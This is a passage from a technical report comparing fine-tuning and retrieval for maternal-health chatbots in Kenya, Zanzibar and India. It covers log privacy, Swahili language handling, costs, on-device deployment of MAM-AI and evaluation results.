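Other teams may eventually benefit from Penda's logs. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release de-identified records paired with GPT-4o's advice within a year of publication, along with expert scores for 2,000 cases. The scores apply to the clinician's final notes, so a high score does not prove that GPT-4o's advice was right. Anyone who wants to train on the advice will still need to check it.

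### Consent and privacy for chatbot logs

ASHAs joined the ASHABot study by tapping "Yes" on a welcome message after a field worker had explained it. The researchers did not show the ASHAs' conversations to supervisors, but staff from Khushi Baby and the research team monitored the questions, and several ASHAs suspected this. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought a male field worker would read it. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that someone would trace the question to her.

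People therefore don't ask the chatbot some of the most important questions, because they know or suspect that someone is reading the log. Telling users who can see their messages and why would correct false fears, though it might confirm some true ones. The purpose can also change. Ramjee and colleagues warn that a government might want to use the logs to assess ASHAs' performance, which would discourage ASHAs from admitting what they don't know.

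The health worker's consent doesn't cover the people she asks about. In one logged question, a health worker asked what to do about a named woman's fight with her husband. Removing the name may not be enough in a community of 1,000 people, where an unusual illness or a family dispute can identify someone. A team could replace the details that aren't medically relevant before reusing such a question, or leave the question out.

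Penda had stronger safeguards because it was handling patient records. In the trial, the system removed names, contact details and national identification numbers before GPT-4o processed a record. For the earlier study, Penda relied on clinicians to keep identifiers out of their free-text notes, then had its data team check. The team found possible identifiers in about five notes per 10,000 and removed them. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean around 200 such notes to find.

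Korom and colleagues used only visits by patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on data without identifiers. This excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study period, but none did. After that, the researchers could no longer tell which records belonged to whom because they had anonymised them.

Withdrawal of consent is harder to honour once a team has trained a model on the logs. The team can delete a conversation from a database or a passage from a corpus in minutes, but the only sure way to remove one person's data from a fine-tuned model is to retrain it without that data. A team that may want to fine-tune later should ask people at sign-up for permission to train on their messages, separately from permission to answer their questions, and set a deadline for withdrawal before training begins.

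## Which method helps in languages with little written text?

Fine-tuning can help a chatbot understand and write a language that was rare in its original training data, but retrieval is still the better source of medical facts. The best-documented success is in Kenya, where Jacaranda Health trained models to sort mothers' text messages, but it had more than 100,000 labelled messages. A team with a few dozen or a few hundred examples will probably gain more from a stronger general model, if that model can handle the language at all.

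### Three tasks in one question

Suppose a midwife types "Mama anapumua mara 14 kwa dakika, nimpe next dose ya magnesium?" She is asking whether to give the next dose of magnesium sulfate to a mother who is breathing 14 times a minute. Like many real messages, hers mixes Swahili and English. The chatbot has to interpret it, find the relevant English-language WHO passage, and write an answer she can follow.

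| Task | Possible failure | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the message | The system treats it as a general pregnancy question | Fine-tuning on labelled messages, or a stronger model |
| Find the passage | The Swahili words don't match the English guideline | Translating the question, or a multilingual embedding model |
| Write the answer | The threshold is right but the Swahili is wrong or unclear | A translation model, fine-tuning on Swahili text, or a stronger model |

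If a system gets each of three tasks right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all three right 73% of the time. A team should therefore measure each task separately before it trains anything, because fine-tuning a model to write better Swahili won't help if the search keeps returning the wrong page.

### Understanding mothers' messages

Jacaranda's free text-message service, PROMPTS, sends advice and reminders to pregnant women and new mothers and lets them ask questions. From 2018, an early system translated incoming messages into English with Google Translate, then used an off-the-shelf Google classifier to predict each message's subject, or intent, such as bleeding or back pain.

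Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, built a replacement that reads the original messages. They started with XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about 100 languages, including Swahili. They trained it further on 939,819 unlabelled messages, then fine-tuned it on about 86,000 that helpdesk staff had labelled using a set of 58 intents. The new system's F1 score was 0.774, compared with 0.671 for the old one. When it labelled a message as about diarrhoea, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 24% for the old one.

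Translation may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also used different classifiers. The labels clearly mattered a lot. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model originally trained only in English, it scored 0.728 on the mixed messages without any translation. The unlabelled messages added much less, raising the score from 0.762 to 0.774 for the large version of XLM-RoBERTa and from 0.746 to 0.770 for a smaller one. They might help more when a team has only a few hundred labels, but the researchers did not test this.

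Jacaranda Health's *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings* (2023) compares several ways to train a classifier. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each intent, so a rare danger sign counts as much as a common question about pregnancy.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning mT5, a multilingual model | 61% | 0.71 |
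| Fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa | 76% | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning Afro-XLMR, a version adapted to African languages | 75% | 0.77 |
| Training similar messages to have similar embeddings, then adding a classifier | 72% | 0.75 |
| Training on unlabelled messages, then fine-tuning | 76% | 0.78 |
| The same, with easily confused intents grouped together | 88% | 0.85 |

The fifth method hid 15% of the words in each unlabelled message and trained the model to guess them. The model became much better at predicting words in mothers' messages (its perplexity fell from 109 to 3.6), but barely better at sorting the messages.

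The last row is not a fair comparison with the others because Jacaranda merged intents that earlier models had confused, such as leg pain and back pain, which made the first choice easier. A second model then picked the exact intent within the group. For general questions about babies, that second model had a balanced accuracy of 79%. If the two models make independent errors at their average rates, about 70% of these messages get the right final label. Grouping is still useful if the broad subject is enough to decide who should answer, but it may not have improved the final labels.

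Jacaranda describes its classifiers as data-efficient, but each of these experiments used about 107,000 labelled messages. The results are good evidence for fine-tuning in an organisation whose helpdesk has labelled messages for years, but weak evidence for fine-tuning in a new project that has only 300 labelled messages.

### From the classifier to a nurse

In a two-week pilot of the new classifier, PROMPTS sent an automatic reply whenever the classifier's confidence in the intent exceeded 75%. Clinicians had vetted the replies, and each intent had one reply for pregnant women and another for women who had given birth. The system then sent a message to check whether the reply had answered the question. It closed the case if the user answered "yes" and sent it to the helpdesk if she gave any other response or none.

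The pilot covered 5,323 messages, split at random between the old and new systems. Zhang and colleagues highlight five intents for which women said "Yes" more often with the new system, but they chose those intents because the improvement was largest there. A senior Jacaranda official said the helpdesk's workload fell by about 12%. But a mother's case also closes if she asks about her baby's yellow eyes and accepts a reply on the wrong subject.

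Alramamneh reports in *Technology in support of maternity*, a magazine report from Kenya, that PROMPTS was receiving between 4,000 and 15,000 messages a day by 2025. About 7% contained danger signs such as bleeding, fever or reduced movement of the baby. The system responded to these by scheduling a call from one of 13 staff, who included nurses and nutritionists. Jacaranda estimated that the program still made errors in 30% of cases.

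On a day with 15,000 messages, 7% would be 1,050 calls, or about 80 for each member of staff. Even on the quietest days, it would be more than 20 each. Better sorting can help nurses call the most urgent women first, but there would still be too few nurses to call everyone in the queue.

### Finding an English passage from a Swahili question

Unlike a classifier with pre-written replies, a retrieval system has to search documents. Keyword search would match only "magnesium", "dose" and "14" in the midwife's question, so it could easily return the instructions for preparing the drug. Translating her question into English first would work with any English search program but could introduce errors, as ASHABot's pilot in Hindi showed.

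A multilingual embedding model avoids the translation step. Its developers train it on matching texts in different languages, so that "anapumua polepole" gets an embedding close to that of "she is breathing slowly". A team could train such a model further on Swahili questions paired with the English passages that answer them, using the same kind of loss as the German hospital study. Nobody would need to write medical answers for this, but someone who reads both languages would have to check the pairs.

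If the corpus is small, the team can instead translate its most important passages in advance and have a bilingual clinician check each one. The search and the answer can then both use the approved Swahili wording. However, every change to a guideline needs a new translation.

There is little published evidence on which of these works best for health questions in African languages. Health-Pariksha doesn't show which works best for Indian languages either, because it used the same retrieval set-up throughout.

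A team can roughly test retrieval across languages with *Dialogues of delivery*, a Ugandan collection of 3,694 questions and answers about maternal health in English, Luganda, Runyankore and Swahili. The collection was made for fine-tuning, but every pair exists in all four languages, so a team could also search the English answers using the Luganda questions and count how often the matching answer comes first. This is probably easier than finding the right paragraph in a guideline, so a system that fails the test is unlikely to work in a clinic.

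### Writing the answer in Swahili

Writing Swahili seems to be harder for general models than reading it. In a now dated comparison, *Domain-Specific Translation with Open-Source Large Language Models*, Wassie, Molaei and Moslem (2024) tested how well models translated medical sentences to and from Swahili, using 1,000 sentences in each direction. They fine-tuned some of the models on 10,000 translated sentences, only 1,000 of them medical. The scores are BLEU, from 0 to 100.

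| Model | Swahili to English, before → after fine-tuning | English to Swahili, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 44.6 → 47.1 | 32.6 → 37.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 29.2 → 38.3 | 10.1 → 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 → 31.6 | 0.6 → 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 47.8, not fine-tuned | 29.7, not fine-tuned |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama-3 8B's score for writing Swahili, but the model still scored well below NLLB-200, a translation-only model less than half the size that had received no extra training. A team that must use a small general model might therefore do better to have it answer in English and then use a translation model to translate the answer.

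Retrieval can also supply examples of the language. When Wassie and colleagues found a similar sentence with its translation and put both in the prompt, the original Llama-3 8B's score for writing Swahili rose from 10.1 to 16.1. A collection of approved translations could therefore help even a team that never trains a model.

None of these overlap scores shows that a translation is safe. In Swahili, one short prefix separates "mpe dawa" ("give her the medicine") from "usimpe dawa" ("don't give her the medicine"). Times of day are also easy to mistranslate. Swahili speakers count the hours from about dawn, so "saa mbili asubuhi", literally "hour two in the morning", means 8 a.m., and a literal translation would move the dose by six hours.

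### How Jacaranda trained UlizaLlama

Jacaranda Health trained a general model to write directly in the local language. It released the first version of UlizaLlama in October 2023, according to its *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* (2024). The developers extended Meta's Llama 2 to Swahili, trained it to respond to general Swahili queries and then adapted it to maternal health. In July 2024 they moved to Llama 3 and added Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu. They trained a separate copy for each language, merged the copies and fine-tuned the result. Alramamneh reports that the training data included messages that mothers had sent to PROMPTS.

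Jacaranda said it built its own model because off-the-shelf models did poorly in languages with little training data and lacked specialised knowledge of fields such as health. It also wanted organisations to be able to run the model on their own servers and so keep control of sensitive data. Retrieval alone would not solve the language problem. But Jacaranda's announcement doesn't mention retrieval, and it gives no figures for the "promising results" it reports in accuracy and fluency. The announcement is therefore evidence that an organisation can build such a model, but not that the model answers better than an ordinary one with retrieved guidelines.

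Training a model in a language also has different risks from training it on medical content. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) trained HelpMum's models on medical questions and answers, and the vaccination model became less safe. A model can learn Swahili grammar from news or stories, where a factual mistake is unlikely to affect a dose. The medical risk returns in the last stage, when developers fine-tune the model on health conversations. A team that wants only better language could use examples at that stage that put the medical content in the prompt and have the model explain it in Swahili.

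### Results for the service and for the model

The strongest evidence for PROMPTS comes from a randomised trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities, reported in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, the service improved women's preparation for childbirth and the care they received afterwards, but its effect on their health is still unknown.

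We can learn almost nothing about UlizaLlama from the trial. It began in November 2021, nearly two years before the first version existed, and it tested the whole service, including reminders, advice messages and the human helpdesk. The same problem affects Jacaranda Health's own finding that women on PROMPTS were 3.5 times as likely to seek care for danger signs as women who were not.

Accounts of the newer models mostly report how much people use them. *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, a 2025 workshop abstract, describes UlizaMama, a model based on Llama 3 that handles more than 12,000 queries a day, with an automated auditor to check its responses. The abstract gives no accuracy figures. MIT Solve's *PROMPTS*, an undated profile of the service, reports more than 15,000 questions a day and describes a system that answers common questions automatically and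 passes higher-risk ones to nurses. In 2024 Jacaranda said staff would review and edit the language model's replies before sending them, so human checking may have become less common as the service grew.

According to the profile, the system now runs on Gemma, Google's family of open models. Jacaranda can reuse its messages and labels with Gemma, but it can't simply transfer the weights it trained for Llama 2 and Llama 3. For a small team, this is a good reason to spend more on the dataset than on any one training run.

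### Have better general models weakened the case for local training?

For *Bridging the Gap* (2024), Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues had translators put medical exam questions into eight African languages and used existing translations for three more. GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the clinical knowledge questions correctly in English and an average of 70.6% in the 11 languages, which did not include Swahili. Llama 3 70B, the best open model they could afford to fine-tune, averaged 40.6%.

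Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B in the language of the test raised scores by an average of 5.6% across the benchmarks. Switching to GPT-4o would have added 30 points on the clinical questions. Machine-translated questions did not always produce significantly different scores from human-translated ones, so machine translation may be good enough for some languages.

*Exploring Zoonotic Disease Knowledge Through AI*, a South African study by De Wet, Govender and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with adding facts to the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 60 questions and answers about rabies in Sepedi, a language with over 4.6 million speakers. The versions without fine-tuning instead received a fixed summary of rabies facts with every question. GPT-4o without fine-tuning did best on all five measures, slightly ahead of its fine-tuned version. Gemini did worst without fine-tuning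 and improved markedly with it, so the summary alone was not enough for the weaker model.

GPT-4o had little to learn from those 60 examples because it had written them in English and translated them into Sepedi before a native speaker corrected them. Gemini, however, was trained on answers from a stronger model. Only one person graded the results, so GPT-4o's narrow lead over its fine-tuned version is weak evidence, but the larger improvement in Gemini is more convincing.

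Results from South Asia also show large differences between general models. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses*, Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues (2026) asked ten gynaecologists to rate the models' answers to pregnancy questions in Telugu, a major Indian language. None of the models had extra training.

| Assistant | Accuracy out of 10, English → Telugu question | Fluency out of 10, English → Telugu question |
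|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10.0 → 9.5 | 9.0 → 9.5 |
| Perplexity | 8.0 → 9.0 | 7.0 → 8.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0 → 8.0 | 7.5 → 8.5 |

All three wrote more fluent Telugu when the question was in Telugu, and two of them also became more accurate. Translating a question into English first can therefore make the answer worse, even if it helps the search. A system could search with the English translation but give the model the original question too, as ASHABot's developers eventually did. The ratings need some caution because the paper doesn't report how many questions it used, and an average of exactly 10 from ten doctors is surprisingly high.

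*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) reaches a more cautious conclusion about Nepali. It found that general models showed promise for accuracy, but that their answers needed to be more adequate, concise and user-friendly before people could rely on them. Much of this concerns how the models answer, so better instructions might be enough.

Newer general models have probably narrowed these gaps, but progress in English or Telugu doesn't guarantee progress in a smaller language. Alhanai and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 23 to 56 points lower in Bambara, a West African language, than in Afrikaans. It therefore made sense for Ren to withdraw the Zanzibar assistant's Swahili prompt until someone had evaluated it.

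Local fine-tuning is still a strong option where the general model handles the language poorly, or where the task is narrow and the labels are quick to produce. In *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, Zhao and Samey fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to separate urgent maternal messages from non-urgent ones, and it beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older general model. A nurse can mark a message as urgent in a few seconds but may need several minutes to write a good answer in Swahili, so a team with little expert time will get far more training examples by asking for urgency labels than for written answers.

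## What does each method cost, and can it run offline?

Fine-tuning costs more than retrieval to prepare and update, almost entirely because of the expert time it needs. The training run can cost less than two hours of a clinician's pay. Retrieval can cost more to run, but only if the system puts a lot of text in every prompt. Both methods can work offline if the model is small enough for the user's device. MAM-AI, the offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, shows how running a small model on the device affects speed and answer quality.

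### A budget for 600 expert answers

The budget below uses the quantities from Prabha and colleagues' surgical study, which had 600 expert answers and about 360 pages of patient guidance. The times and pay are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures. One expert takes 15 minutes to write an answer, and another takes five minutes to review it. Choosing and checking a page of guidance takes five minutes. Two experts each grade 150 test answers, at three minutes per answer. Everyone earns $20 an hour.

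| Item | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 600 answers | 150 hours | – |
| Reviewing the answers | 50 hours | – |
| Choosing and checking 360 pages | – | 30 hours |
| Grading the test answers | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Total expert time | 215 hours | 45 hours |
| Cost of expert time | $4,300 | $900 |
| Training the model or embedding the corpus | $22.50 | $0.04 |

The last row uses prices that Google Cloud listed in late November 2026. Google charges for training by the number of tokens in the training file multiplied by the number of epochs. If each pair has 250 tokens, training on 450 pairs for 20 epochs uses 2.25 million tokens. That would cost $22.50 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, at $10 per million tokens, and about $1.50 for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. A team will probably need several runs, since Prabha and colleagues tried four sizes of added module and several training lengths.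 Ten full runs of Gemini would cost $225.

A smaller training set would narrow the gap. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Writing and reviewing 100 would take about 33 hours, close to the 30 hours for the corpus, but so few examples would probably change little beyond the format and tone of the chatbot's answers. The budget also leaves out software work, and retrieval probably needs more of it because someone has to split the documents and build the search.

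### How prompt length affects running costs

Providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. The twenty long passages in the surgical study added about 41,000 tokens to each prompt. Three short passages, as in MAM-AI, would add 900 tokens if they averaged 300 tokens each.

The next table shows the cost of answering 70,000 questions, the number ASHABot received in 2025. The costs are based on an assumed 1,000 tokens for the instructions and question, and 200 for the answer. The Gemini 3.8 Flash figures use the standard price that starts in January 2027, which is double the 2026 introductory price.

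| Passages in each prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210 | $39 | $19 |
| Three of 300 tokens | $305 | $54 | $28 |
| Twenty of 2,048 tokens | $4,511 | $755 | $449 |

A fine-tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash without retrieval would cost the same as the first row, since Google does not charge extra for running the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuned versions of some other Gemini models cost 1.5 times the normal price if the team chooses where the model runs, which data-protection rules may require.

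Fine-tuning saves money on prompts but costs more to prepare. The number of questions at which the two balance is

$$n = \frac{C_{\text{FT}} - C_{\text{RAG}}}{k\,\ell\,p}$$

$C_{\text{FT}}$ and $C_{\text{RAG}}$ are the preparation costs of fine-tuning and retrieval, $k$ is the number of passages, $\ell$ is the length of each passage in tokens, and $p$ is the price per token. In the budget, expert time costs $3,400 more for fine-tuning than for retrieval. With twenty long passages on Gemini 3.8 Flash, fine-tuning would recover that difference after about 55,000 questions, or less than ten months at ASHABot's rate. With three short passages, it would take 2.5 million questions, or 36 years. A team worried about running costs should therefore try shorter prompts before it pays for training, and check that the answers don't get worse.

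Text repeated across prompts can cost less. Google charges a tenth of the normal price to reuse such text with Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus a storage fee in some cases. This discount suits a system like AI Consult, which includes a fixed guideline summary in every prompt. It saves little on retrieved passages, because they change with the question.

### What a changed drug dose requires

The times below are for a hypothetical case in which the health ministry changes the maintenance dose of magnesium sulfate, 12 of the 600 answers mention the dose, and 10 of the 150 test questions are about the drug.

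| Step | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | Find and replace passages, 1 hour | Rewrite and review 12 answers, 4 hours |
| Update the system | Re-index the passages, less than a cent | Retrain the model, $22.50 |
| Retest | 10 questions, 1 hour | 150 questions, 15 hours |
| Total expert time | 2 hours | 19 hours |

Testing accounts for most of the difference in cost. Adding a passage can affect only the questions that retrieve it, which the team can find by running its test questions through the search before and after the change, whereas retraining can change the answer to any question. The test should also include patient cases, because a model can learn a new number and still apply the old one, as GPT-4o did with the age for RSV vaccination.

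Retrieval also carries a risk, because if the team updates a dose but misses a copy of the old one, perhaps in a training manual, the search may put both doses in one prompt.

Twelve such changes a year would take 204 more hours with fine-tuning than with retrieval. At $20 an hour, plus the cost of training, that comes to about $4,350. This would cancel what fine-tuning saves on prompts in a year, even compared with retrieval that uses twenty long passages. The team could collect its corrections and retrain twice a year, but the chatbot would give the old dose until the next retraining. If the team includes retrieved passages in its training examples, many updates will need only a new passage.

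An update reaches an offline device only when someone delivers it. MAM-AI's searchable corpus is a 275 MB file and its language model is 3.66 GB, so a corrected corpus is about one-thirteenth the size of a retrained model. Ren gives each version of the corpus a number and a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which a team could use to check that a device has the current guidance. Each passage also has an identifier computed from its text, so a developer can see which passages have changed.

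### Which commercial models can a team still fine-tune?

Fewer leading commercial models can be fine-tuned than a year ago. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including customers' fine-tuned versions. A clinic that relies on one of these versions will have to train another model and repeat its tests, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity. Microsoft offers the same models through its cloud service and, as of March 2026, planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

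Google still sells fine-tuning for several Gemini models, the newest being Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its price list includes no Gemini 4 model. It also offers training for open models such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma 3 and MedGemma 1.5 4B. In June 2026, Amazon's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed its Nova models and Anthropic's much older Claude 3 Haiku. A team that fine-tunes may therefore have to use a weaker base model than it could with retrieval, and a stronger base model may help more than the fine-tuning.

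Providers also retire commercial models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists 19 May 2027 as the earliest retirement date, only a year after the model's release. A retrieval team must also choose and test a replacement, but it can keep its corpus and has no training to repeat.

A team that downloads an open model can keep using it for as long as it has hardware to run it, so a provider can't force the team to retire it. AWS customers can fine-tune Gemma 4 E4B, the model in MAM-AI, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026).

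### How MAM-AI runs without a connection

Health facilities in Zanzibar do not have reliable internet access, so Ren put every part of MAM-AI on an Android device. Questions, which may describe a patient, therefore never leave the device. The app uses EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model with 300 million weights, to find the three closest matches to a question among 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents. Gemma 4 E4B, with four billion weights compressed to four bits each, then writes the answer with citations.

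The models and corpus take up about 4.3 GB. Staff can download them once over Wi-Fi, or copy them from a USB drive or memory card.

Ren measured the speed on a high-end OnePlus tablet with 16 GB of memory. A complete answer took a median of 43 seconds on the main processor, the app's default because it works on more devices. On the graphics processor it took 19 seconds, and the first word appeared about a second after the search finished. Searching the passages added less than two seconds.

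Offline, each extra passage adds time instead of cost. On the main processor, answers took about 28 seconds with no passages and 85 with fifteen, and they passed Ren's one-minute limit after about five passages. Twenty long passages would not fit, because Ren limits the prompt and answer together to 4,096 tokens, the length of two full passages in the surgical study. Beyond about 5,000 tokens, a numerical precision problem on the graphics processor made the model print endless asterisks.

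Nurse-midwives would probably wait longer than these figures. Ren estimates that the cheaper devices likely to be used in the field would be about half as fast, which would mean a wait of nearly 90 seconds on the main processor. The timings also come from tests with an earlier set of instructions that produced shorter answers. Ren did not measure battery use or whether the device slows down as it heats up over a shift.

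Gemma 4 E4B needs a device with at least 6 GB of memory, and preferably 8 GB. The smaller Gemma 4 E2B needs 4 GB and takes about 21 seconds on the tablet's main processor. But in tests without retrieval, an LLM judge rated about 26% of E2B's answers harmful, compared with 16% of E4B's. A cheaper phone with only enough memory for E2B could therefore give less safe advice.

Unreliable connections and patient privacy are much better reasons to work offline than avoiding charges per question, which are low. At the prices above, asking Gemini 3.8 Flash ten questions a day, with three short passages each time, would cost a nurse-midwife about $16 a year. Even if a suitable phone cost only $200, the same money would pay for more than 12 years of questions.

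### How new instructions reduced evasive answers

Ren rewrote the model's instructions, which cut evasive answers on the 312 Kenyan cases from 33% to 3%. The new instructions describe the user as a trained clinician, not a patient. The model must give concrete first steps before any advice to refer, and must never decline a clinical question, even one that mentions a place outside Zanzibar. It may name standard drugs and doses, with a reminder to check the local formulary.

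These changes also doubled key-fact recall from 13.9% to 27.9%. Key-fact recall is the share of the facts on a physician's list that the answer included. An LLM judge scored the answers, and Ren had checked that judge against physicians' ratings on another dataset. Ren tested the new instructions as a whole, so we don't know which change helped most.

The model also became slightly more likely to make claims that its sources did not support. In a separate test, Ren gave it relevant guideline passages for 2,989 questions. Answers flagged as refusals fell from 27 to seven, but answers flagged for unsupported claims rose from 28 to 55. That is under 2% of the answers, but those claims would appear beside real citations, where a busy nurse-midwife might not notice them.

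### Why better retrieval did not improve the answers

Ren also compared answers with and without retrieval, using two embedding models. Gecko was the one in an earlier version of the app. These are the key-fact scores on the Kenyan cases:

| Retrieval | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 32.8% |
| Gecko | 12.5% | 26.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 12.6% | 27.9% |

Under both sets of instructions, the model included more of the key facts without retrieval than with it. Switching to the better embedding model barely changed the answers.

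Retrieval did well when Ren tested it separately by running 3,185 clinical queries against the corpus. Of the passages that EmbeddingGemma ranked in the top three, 78% were at least partly useful, up from 48% with Gecko. EmbeddingGemma came third of seven search methods, about eight percentage points behind the best, a commercial model that runs online. For 70% of the queries, at least one of EmbeddingGemma's top three passages was complete and specific enough to answer the question.

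The results on the Kenyan cases are less reassuring than Ren's conclusion that on-device retrieval is essentially solved. Only 40% of EmbeddingGemma's top three passages were useful, and their average relevance was 2.1 out of 6. For 89% of the cases, the corpus contained a specific passage that at least one of the seven methods ranked in its top 20, so part of the problem is that the best passages often didn't reach the model.

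Ren asked MAM-AI about the treatment of a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", then repeated the question with the medical term "hyperemesis gravidarum". The first search found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs and listed the tests she needed. The second found a definition from the same book, a study exercise and a general passage that mentioned "an antiemetic", and the answer recommended an antiemetic without naming one. MAM-AI stayed close to its passages both times, but this helped only when they contained the treatment.

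Ren suggests other causes too. The model may fail to use a good passage, three passages may contain only part of a long procedure, and guidelines may not cover some questions well. The study can't show how much each contributes. With ideal passages, Ren measured faithfulness but not key facts, so the study also can't show how complete the answers would be with a perfect search.

Ren fine-tuned two small models to reorder Gecko's results, using 158,993 machine-graded pairs of queries and passages. The share of useful passages rose from 49% to between 72% and 79% on the retrieval test, but it stayed below 30% on the Kenyan cases, and the answers did not improve. A team should therefore test its search on its users' real questions before training models to improve it.

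Ren also tried using the passages' similarity to the question to decide when to skip retrieval because the passages were poor. The strictest cut-off discarded three-quarters of the specific, complete passages, and most of the passages it kept were still not specific enough. The app therefore can't rely on similarity scores alone to decide when to use its search results.

The Kenyan cases seem to test mostly general clinical knowledge, such as how to treat burns or choking. They don't show whether retrieval helps when a Zanzibar protocol differs from common practice. Ren keeps retrieval to cover such local rules and to let a nurse-midwife check the cited passage.

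### A more faithful model or a more helpful one

Ren considered two models of the same size for the device, Gemma 4 E4B and the older Gemma 3n E4B. The table also includes Qwen3.5-397B, which is far too large for a phone. All three used retrieval and the new instructions, except in the last row, where Ren gave them ideal passages.

| Measure | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
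| Key facts included | 27.9% | 35.1% | 42.0% |
| Evasive answers | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| Dangerous answers, out of 312 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Answers unfaithful to ideal passages | 3.3% | 6.5% | 3.7% |

Gemma 3n gave more complete answers than Gemma 4, but about twice as many were potentially harmful. It recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis and, for a jaundiced newborn, a drug that can contribute to brain damage. A second language model judged about ten of the 11 Gemma 3n answers rated dangerous to be real errors. It judged the one Gemma 4 answer rated dangerous to be correct first aid for choking. Ren therefore chose Gemma 4 and used the instructions to make it more helpful.

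The unfaithfulness rates are probably too low, because the first stage of checking missed some errors. Ren estimated the missed errors from small samples, which raised the rates to 23% for Gemma 4 and 46% for Gemma 3n. Ren considers these estimates unreliable because they count sound advice as an error if it is missing from the three passages, which penalises long answers. Gemma 4 still does better than Gemma 3n on both measures, but no clinician has checked the judgements. A 15.7% rate of potentially harmful answers is also high for a medical tool.

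A larger model would help more than a better search. In tests without retrieval, key-fact recall rose from 33% with Gemma 4 E4B to about 47% with models of 28 to 36 billion weights. In the same tests, the share of harmful answers fell from 16% to between 6% and 9% with the 26- and 33-billion-weight Gemmas. Even larger models did no better on key facts. E4B scored about the same with its original 16-bit weights, so compression was not the problem.

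A clinic with a usable connection could run Gemma 4 26B online for less than $30 per 70,000 questions and use the small model when the connection fails. It should test the larger model with and without retrieval, because retrieved passages lowered larger models' scores more than E4B's on HealthBench, a physician-designed test. The app would also have to tell users before a question leaves the device.

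### The fine-tuned version that Ren did not test

Ren did not compare MAM-AI with a version fine-tuned on local answers, so the results don't show which method works better on a phone. Fine-tuning adds no work when the model runs, so a fine-tuned model that needed no passages would save about 15 seconds per answer on the tablet's main processor. But it would lose the citations, and each correction would require a new 3.66 GB model unless the app could load small LoRA files separately.

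Ren instead proposes training the small model on examples that include passages, so that it learns to use the relevant ones and ignore the rest. A larger model could write some of the answers for clinicians to check. If the trained model did better with live retrieval than without it, part of the problem was probably that the original model used passages poorly.

MAM-AI also has no results from real use, because a funding delay prevented a planned study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. The benchmark questions are complete and in English, but a nurse-midwife on a ward might type half a sentence in Swahili, and might give up after waiting a minute and a half for an answer on a cheaper phone.

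## How can the chatbot be tested when expert time is short?

A chatbot that uses retrieval can run without expert-written answers, but a team needs expert judgements to know how safe it is. Even when the guideline is correct, the search may return the wrong page, the model may misread the right one, or a woman who is bleeding heavily may receive advice about her diet. To find out how often these errors happen, the team needs clinicians to judge messages, passages and answers. Each judgement usually takes less time than writing a training answer, and one or two hundred can expose a serious problem.

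### How MATRI handles a message

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a university, a technology company, a non-profit and a hospital built and tested MATRI, a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India. The team had little expert time, but they had 781 questions that women had typed into an older service in English, Hindi and Assamese. They chose retrieval because fine-tuning would have needed a large amount of local labelled data.

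MATRI first works out whether a message is about pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a baby, because the same symptom can need a different response in each case. A pregnant woman with a fever of 102°F needs care that day, but the same fever in a newborn is an emergency. It then uses fixed rules to look for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" or "want to die". If none match, it compares the message's embedding with those of 22 emergency descriptions. A similarity of 0.50 or more counts as an immediate emergency, and one from 0.30 up to 0.50 means the woman needs care that day.

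If its rules detect an immediate emergency, MATRI sends an expert-written template with no generated advice. Otherwise it combines keyword and vector search, reorders the results with a second model, and gives the top seven passages to GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. GPT-4 Turbo must begin its reply with an urgency label, so the program can still switch to a template if the rules missed an emergency. In tests across the three languages, this second check produced 160 of the 263 escalations.

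### What MATRI's tests found

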